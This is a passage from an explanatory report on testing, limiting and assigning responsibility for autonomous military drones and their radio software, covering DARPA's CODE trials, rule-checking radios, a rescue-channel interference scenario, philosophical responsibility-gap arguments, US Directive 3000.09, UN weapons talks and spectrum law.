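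### DARPA's CODE flights

Between about 2017 and 2019, DARPA tested on-board decisions by teams of drones in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE. DARPA (2018) reported on early flights at China Lake in California, where software controlled the direction, height, speed and sensors of modified Tigershark drones.

Three weeks of ground and flight tests followed at Yuma in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), a human commander gave the team its objectives. The aircraft then searched for and engaged targets, including some that appeared without warning, against simulated air defences. For long periods they had neither communications nor satellite navigation.

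The final CODE demonstration, in February 2019, consisted of four runs with six real Tigersharks and up to 14 simulated aircraft. DARPA (2019) announced that the drones achieved their objectives even with communications and satellite navigation offline. Previously, a drone that lost its link went back to its last programmed mission, but the CODE aircraft could share information and respond to new targets together.

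In CODE, real aircraft kept working as a team without a pilot's orders. But DARPA's announcements include no success rate, no count of wrong decisions and no comparison with pilots or with drones that returned to their programmed mission. Four runs were too few to give a useful failure rate anyway, because software that failed half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of completing all four without a failure.

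DARPA did not specify whether anyone jammed the radios or switched them off. The threats and countermeasures in the final demonstration were virtual, so the flights are weak evidence about real jamming.

The Tigersharks also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA planned to use. If the software takes five seconds to plan, a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time, while one ten times as fast covers 1.5 km. DARPA scaled down the simulated threats to suit the slower drones. This was reasonable for a demonstration, but it left open whether the software could keep up in a faster aircraft.

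DARPA's CODE programme has ended, and DARPA reported the results itself. The 2026 tests by L3Harris and Shield AI are newer but no more independent. The Department of Defense issued a manual for operational testing of autonomous systems in December 2024, but at that time it excluded reinforcement learning, which much anti-jamming research relies on, until test procedures matured.

### An opponent who adapts

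The 1% bound holds only if future flights resemble the tests, and an enemy will try to make them different. Suppose the software can handle 299 jamming patterns but fails against a 300th. If a tester picks one of the 300 at random for each of 300 flights, there is a 37% chance that the bad pattern never comes up. An enemy who discovers that pattern can use it on every flight, raising the failure rate from one in 300 to 100%.

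On-off jamming exploits the same kind of gap in testing. A drone that turns back when it stops receiving orders will pass any test in which the jammer stays on, but such a test doesn't show how the drone behaves when the jamming repeatedly starts and stops.

Testers can use a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The team could receive a copy of the drone, since an enemy might recover one after a crash, and change its tactics between flights. Testers would record how many flights the team needed to find an attack that works. The Department of Defense recommends testing against simulated adversaries and using red teams after a system enters service. It also warns that real adversaries may differ from what testers assume.

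The department regards any test of software that learns in service as only a snapshot. Such software can forget how to handle rare emergencies when routine flights dominate what it learns. Even training twice on the same data can produce two different models, according to the department's 2024 manual. A pass therefore applies only to the version the testers flew.

### Putting pilots through the same tests

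Pilots should have to meet the same standard. For a pilot, too, 300 clean flights show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. They are weak evidence about other pilots, or about the same pilot at the end of a night shift, so a fair test needs several pilots, some of them tired. The Department of Defense suggests using existing proficiency standards for human operators as a benchmark, but concedes that relevant ones may not exist.

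The evidence on delay is the strongest, because Thirtyacre measured pilots' performance in simulated dogfights under controlled delays. Testers who measure how quickly software responds need to time the pilots too, and should not compare the software's time with NASA's planning figures for how long a pilot takes to respond.

Most evidence about human error comes from accidents such as those at Ballina and Nogales. These accidents show how people fail but not how often, because accident reports don't include the flights on which someone caught the mistake in time.

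Workload depends partly on staffing. According to DARPA's *CODE* programme page, most military drones of the time needed continuous control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, supported by many analysts. DARPA wanted one person to command several aircraft, which would save staff but give that person more to do.

Suppose one pilot supervises six drones, each with the jamming detector described above. Together the detectors would raise about 214 false alarms an hour, and checking each one for 8 seconds would take the pilot more than 28 minutes of every hour. If a real jammer cut off all six drones at once, and the pilot could still reach them by another link, dealing with them one at a time would take 48 seconds, and the last drone would fly almost a kilometre in that time.

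These figures are calculated, so testers should measure how pilots perform with one, three and six drones. Comparing the software only with an overloaded pilot would repeat the mistake of comparing it with a pilot on a poor link. Comparing it with six pilots flying one drone each would test judgement more fairly, although it would cost more.

A pilot who only supervises must also notice when the software is wrong, despite the tendency to trust it that Blanchard and Bruun described. Testers can measure this by having the software occasionally propose a bad channel or route without warning and counting how many the pilot rejects.

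Pilots can also solve problems that nobody planned for, and a test of set tasks won't measure that ability. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out how to do it with the same bomb. Some trials should therefore include a problem that neither the pilots nor the software's developers have seen before.

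## Setting limits and deciding who answers for the result

Tests can't cover every situation a drone will meet, so people who let it act on its own also need to limit what it may do. A limit rules out certain outcomes without anyone approving each choice, and it still applies when the link fails. But someone has to write the limit and keep it up to date, and that person may share the blame if the limit is wrong.

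### A program that can refuse the radio

A designer could build the limits into the software that picks the channels, but if that software learns, engineers would have to keep checking that it stays within them. In the 2000s DARPA tried another approach in XG (neXt Generation), a programme to let radios use spectrum that others leave idle. In XG, one piece of software looks for usable frequencies and proposes a transmission, and another checks the proposal against a set of rules. According to DARPA's *XG Communications Program Information Briefing* (2005), the checker can approve the proposal, reject it or add constraints.

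Suppose the radio proposes to transmit at 1 watt on channel 5 near a hospital. If the rules ban channel 5 near hospitals, the checker rejects the proposal and the radio has to make a different one. If the rules only limit the power there to 0.1 watts, the checker can allow the radio to use channel 5 at that power.

The rules can come from several authorities. DARPA's briefing lists regulators' rules on interference, military rules on priorities and mission needs, and rules for the radio itself, such as its maximum power. Operators can download new rules and revoke old ones.

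Keeping the checker separate makes testing easier because the checker doesn't learn. Engineers can retrain the other program as often as they like, provided it can reach the transmitter only through the checker. A radio that hops 2,000 times a second may not have time to check each hop separately, but the checker can approve a list of channels in advance.

Denker, Elenius and colleagues built a checker of this kind and demonstrated it on several sets of rules, including the Irish regulator's rules for spectrum reserved for a 2007 conference. IEEE, the engineering standards body, published a standard language for such rules in 2020. It is now revising its original 2011 standard, which proved less useful to developers than IEEE had hoped.

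Writing the rules is the harder job, because a program cannot apply an instruction such as "keep clear of rescuers" until someone translates it into specific channels, places, times and power levels. The program also needs the drone's position, so an enemy who spoofs that position could make it apply the rules for somewhere else. If no rule mentions a channel, the program should block it, because the rule writers are more likely to have overlooked the channel than to have meant to permit it.

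Revoking a rule requires a working link, which the drone may not have, but a rule with an expiry time lapses without one. A commander could permit eight channels for an hour, after which the drone may use only two that are reserved for it all day. But a drone cut off for a long time then has the fewest channels when it most needs them.

### Limits on place, time and transmission

A separate program can also enforce a boundary on the map, but it has to act before the drone gets there. If the program checks once a second, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres between checks. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 50 metres. Adding 10 metres for errors in position puts the program's limit 80 metres inside the real boundary. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it needs room to turn.

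Time limits matter most for an armed drone. On-board target tracking usually covers the last 5 to 50 seconds of a flight, so a 60-second permission to attack would cover the whole approach and end a search long before the fuel ran out. But an attack drone that breaks off still has to come down somewhere, so the commander needs to choose a site before launch, and the designer needs to provide a way to disarm the warhead.

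A commander may also order radio silence so that an enemy cannot locate the drone. The checker can enforce this by blocking every transmission while the receiver stays on for orders. Other software has to allow for the silence too. If the ground station treats missing replies as a lost link, it may raise its transmit power or change channel, which could give away the pilot's position. The order should specify whether the transponder stays on, since other aircraft may depend on it.

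### Orders the drone must always obey

Some orders, such as "stop transmitting", "turn back" and "break off the attack", should override the drone's software. The drone has to accept them on any link from a sender who has the right key. An enemy may steal the key, so each of these orders should have consequences the owner can tolerate. A false "turn back" would lose the owner a flight, which is far less harmful than a false "attack".

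These orders are short enough to send very slowly, which makes them much harder to jam than ordinary commands. In the running example, the armed drone flies toward a jammer 12 km from the pilot, and ordinary commands stop reaching it 6 km from the jammer. A 256-bit order has room for the command, a serial number and a code proving who sent it. At 100 bits per second, a thousandth of the normal rate, it would take about 2.6 seconds to send. Sending 1,000 times more slowly helps as much as transmitting with 1,000 times the power. By the free-space formula, the order would get through until the drone was about 370 metres from the jammer, or 18 seconds from impact.

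A real receiver so close to a jammer might be overloaded well before that, and it would have to listen for the slow signal throughout the flight. Even so, the pilot could still call off the attack for most of the five minutes when normal control was impossible. The expectation that the link will be jammed is therefore not a good enough reason to leave out such an order.

### What to record and when to send it

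A drone that makes its own choices should record each request to the checker, the answer, the version of the rules and the readings behind the request. It should also record which orders arrived and which it rejected. The ground station should keep a similar record, with its clock synchronized to the drone's, because an order the pilot sent may never have reached the drone.

If each log entry takes 200 bytes and the radio makes one request every 50 milliseconds, a 30-minute flight produces 7.2 megabytes. Sending the full log over a 100-kilobit-per-second link would take almost ten minutes. Sending only the entries for 36 channel changes would take about 0.6 seconds, so the drone should send those as soon as the link returns and keep the rest for later. If the drone never comes back, like the helicopter at Ballina, those first entries may be all that investigators get.

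Somebody also has to read the records. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage. But engineers have to build logging in from the start, so uncertainty about monitoring matters even at that stage.

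### A drone on the rescue channel

Suppose a drone takes off at 10:00 with a list of eight channels it is permitted to use. A friendly rescue team nearby is listening on a channel not on the list. At 10:20 jamming forces the team to move to channel 7, which is on the list. The team tells the spectrum authority, the office that assigns frequencies in the area, and at 10:25 the authority removes channel 7 from the list and notifies every unit.

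At 10:30 a jammer blocks the drone's commands. The drone finds that channel 7 is quiet and reports over the downlink that it is moving there. The ground station follows and the link works again, as the designer of the drone's software intended.

The rescue team is 3 km from the drone and 2 km from an injured climber. The drone transmits at 1 watt and the climber's handheld radio at 0.1 watts. In free space, the drone's signal at the team's receiver is (1 ÷ 0.1) × (2 ÷ 3)² ≈ 4.4 times as strong as the climber's, so the team can no longer hear the climber's calls.

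The drone checked the channel first. But the climber was saving battery by calling for two seconds every minute, so a one-millisecond check had only about a 1 in 30 chance of coinciding with a call. The rescue team was only listening, so the drone could not detect it. Capping the drone's power would not have helped much either, because keeping its signal to a tenth of the climber's would have meant transmitting at about 23 milliwatts, which is probably too weak to carry video 10 km.

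| | What they knew by 10:30 | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer** | A quiet channel may have people listening on it, and lists go out of date | Made the ground station send the latest list automatically |
| **Commander** | A rescue was under way in the area | Kept the rescuers' backup channels off the drone's list |
| **Pilot** | That channel 7 was taken, if the notice had arrived | Updated the drone before the link failed, or ordered it off channel 7 afterwards |
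| **Spectrum authority** | The team had moved to channel 7 | Given the team a reserved backup channel, and checked that the notice arrived |

The authority changed the list five minutes before the drone lost its uplink. Sending a new 200-byte list takes 16 milliseconds, so the radio did not cause the delay. If the notice was on the pilot's screen at 10:26 and the pilot left it for later, much of the fault is the pilot's. If the notice was in an inbox at headquarters for those five minutes, blaming the pilot would be unfair.

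After 10:30 the mistake was still easy to correct, because changing the channel had restored the pilot's control. A pilot who had seen the notice could have moved the drone within seconds, and the team might have missed one call. If nobody realized what had caused the missed calls until 10:40, the team would have missed about ten.

The easiest way to protect the rescuers was to reserve one backup channel for them before take-off, which would have left the drone with seven. Asking the pilot to approve every channel change would have helped only if the pilot knew about the team, and a pilot who knew could have sent the new list instead.

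The Pentagon is trying to shorten such delays. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes Project Spectrum Strike, software that uses AI to coordinate and approve federal use of radio frequencies. A memorandum signed on 28 September 2026 supports the project as part of an effort to get anti-drone equipment to troops faster. If such software also updated the lists aboard drones, it could almost eliminate the five-minute gap. But a program would then be setting the limits as well as choosing within them, and it would need its own record of who approved what.

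### When nobody could have predicted the choice

In the rescue case, people can argue about how to divide the blame, but there are plausible candidates. Some philosophers have argued that with certain machines there may be nobody to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the usual view that people answer for a machine only if they can predict its behavior and have some control over it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so blaming either would be unfair. He argued that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

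The argument that a learning radio creates a gap in responsibility is weaker than it looks in the drone's case. Nobody could have predicted that the radio would pick channel 7 at 10:30, but everyone knew it would pick one of the eight channels on a list. The people who approved the list didn't need to predict which one if they had made sure that all eight were acceptable. A preset hopping schedule would also have used channel 7 about an eighth of the time, and nobody thinks that such a schedule creates a gap in responsibility.

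If the rescue team had moved without telling anyone, perhaps nobody would have been to blame. It would have been an ordinary accident, the kind that also happens with radios people tune by hand.

Limits are much less effective for an armed drone that searches for its own target. A commander can restrict it to one district for one hour, but the district will still contain many things it must not attack, as in the earlier example, where 490 of the 500 vehicles were civilian. A radio can use any channel on a good list, but most of the vehicles in even a carefully drawn search area are not acceptable targets. Matthias's argument is therefore stronger here, unless the commander can find an area that contains only military targets, such as a stretch of sea occupied only by an enemy flotilla.

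In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asked who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned that the machine could make such mistakes, and once it makes its own choices, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

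Critics can reply that the commander is rarely so blameless. In the example of the 500 vehicles, about 25 of the 34 vehicles the software selected were civilian. A commander who knew this and launched the drone anyway would be reckless and clearly responsible for the deaths. Commanders are also responsible for the artillery barrages they order, even though they don't know where each shell will land.

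This reply works better for bad software than for good software. Suppose extensive tests found very few errors, and then the drone attacked an ambulance for a reason that nobody had foreseen. The commander and the designer were both careful. A shell with a hidden defect could kill the same people without anyone being at fault, but Sparrow would answer that the shell did not select the ambulance. He and his critics disagree mainly about whether that difference matters. Their disagreement has little bearing on a change of channel, which selects no one to be harmed. If the climber later dies because the team missed a call, the question is whether someone was negligent.

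### Control without approving each choice

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets out a different test, with two conditions for people to control a machine that acts without them. The first, tracking, requires the machine to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The term does not refer here to following a target on video. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the machine can do and accept that they may have to answer for it.

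The drone on channel 7 was out of control by the first condition, even though its link had just been restored. Its radio responded to how quiet the channel was, but its users also wanted to avoid interfering with rescuers. With an up-to-date list, it would have responded to both. Approval from a pilot who did not know about the rescuers would not have helped, so pressing a button is not enough for control on this account. The second condition is easy to meet if a named person approves the list and knows how quickly it goes out of date.

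The first condition is much harder to meet in an attack. The software may not respond if someone surrenders or a child comes near the vehicle, though there is less time for this to happen when it follows a chosen vehicle for 20 seconds than when it searches for an hour. The second condition can also fail. A pilot who marks a point on a map without knowing how often the software mistakes buses for trucks does not understand what the machine can do.

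Both conditions come in degrees, and the philosophers did not say how many reasons a drone must respond to or how well the pilot must understand it. This is the account's weakness, because two reviewers could apply the test honestly and disagree. The account still allows control without a live link, which a rule requiring a person to approve every action could not.

The simplest reply to all three arguments is that whoever set the limits is responsible, and US policy comes close to this. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) made commanders and heads of agencies responsible for keeping the use of AI within civil liberties and privacy law at every level of command. It also requires contracts or other means to prevent any company from disabling or degrading an AI system on which American forces depend.

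Suppliers have tried to set limits too. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A government that insists on setting the limits itself will find it harder to blame the supplier when a limit is missing.

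The reply works well for the radio, because the people who approve the channels can find out who else is using them. It is fair for an attack only if the commander knows the software's error rate, has time to consider it and can refuse to launch; otherwise, the army has only picked someone to blame. The designer must also answer for whether the limits work, since no commander can inspect the code.

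### What the US weapons directive covers

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version described here took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered an update by 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether it has been replaced. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treats the update as pending and says people routinely confuse the existing categories.

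Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. On-board target tracking is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone told to find and attack any tank of a certain type is autonomous.

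Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. The main exceptions are defensive systems that an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need these reviews.

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Weapons must also complete an attack within the time and area that commanders intend. If they can't, they must stop or get more input from an operator. A drone that has lost its link can't get more input, so it has to stop once the time runs out.

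American practice may be moving further from human approval of each action. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 that anticipates AI starting actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

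The directive doesn't cover changing channel on a camera drone, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Changing channel on an armed drone doesn't make the weapon autonomous, because the change neither selects nor attacks a target. But the directive lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and designers have to minimise failures that could lead to an unintended attack. Testers must therefore examine an armed drone's radio software too.

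A drone that chooses enemy transmitters and jams them probably counts as an autonomous weapon, because the directive covers "non-kinetic" force, meaning force that does not rely on physical impact. The senior reviews do not apply, however, if the drone uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The drone on channel 7 is different because it disrupted a radio by accident and did not use force against anyone.

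CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also cover the software that directs weapons, since that software may be what chooses the target. Its proposed definition is still based on selecting and engaging targets, which would exclude the radio. But the paper adds that the directive should cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Read literally, that could include a radio that keeps an attack drone connected by changing channels. Senior officials would then have to review radios that help a pilot stay in control, which would be a poor use of their time.

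### The law of armed conflict and the UN talks

The law of armed conflict applies to attacks with any weapon. Its main modern text, the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. Armies must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

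The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes this law, holds that people bear these duties and cannot pass them to a machine. On that reading, a commander must be able to foresee what the weapon is likely to attack. The ICRC wants a new treaty to spell out what this requires. The treaty would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

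The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, so a change of channel is not an attack. But the protocol also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. A commander who let drones use channels on which civilian rescuers were known to be listening might well breach that duty, even without an attack.

Governments have discussed an agreement on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under a UN convention on conventional weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), they still have not agreed on a definition of these weapons. The UN General Assembly had called on the convention's members to finish a set of elements for an agreement, with a view to future negotiations. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, having agreed on such elements without deciding whether the result should be binding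 (United Nations, 2026).

Earlier in the year, some delegates had objected that the draft left out language on predictability, reliability and traceability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Traceability matters here because it is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second condition, and in practice it would depend on logs.

At the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, members gave the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal.

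Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The talks produced no new rule that binds anyone in 2026. They also concern lethal weapons that select and attack targets, so even a strict treaty would be unlikely to cover a decision purely about communication.

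### Spectrum rules

The rules that cover a change of channel are the spectrum rules. The ITU Constitution, a treaty among the agency's member states, requires them to run all radio stations without causing harmful interference to one another's services. They may run their military radios as they choose, but those must still, as far as possible, follow the rules on helping with distress calls and preventing harmful interference. The ITU's Radio Regulations count any interference that endangers a safety service as harmful.

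If the rescue team in the example came from a neighbouring country, these international rules would apply, though "as far as possible" gives an army at war a lot of discretion. If the team and the drone belonged to the same country, mainly national rules would apply. In the United States, the NTIA manages the federal government's use of spectrum, including the military's, and the FCC regulates everyone else's.

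Many civilian drones use unlicensed bands, where under FCC rules a device must not cause harmful interference and must accept any interference it receives. If the FCC notifies the operator that the device is causing harmful interference, the operator must stop using it until the problem is fixed. This duty applies whether a person or software chose the channel.
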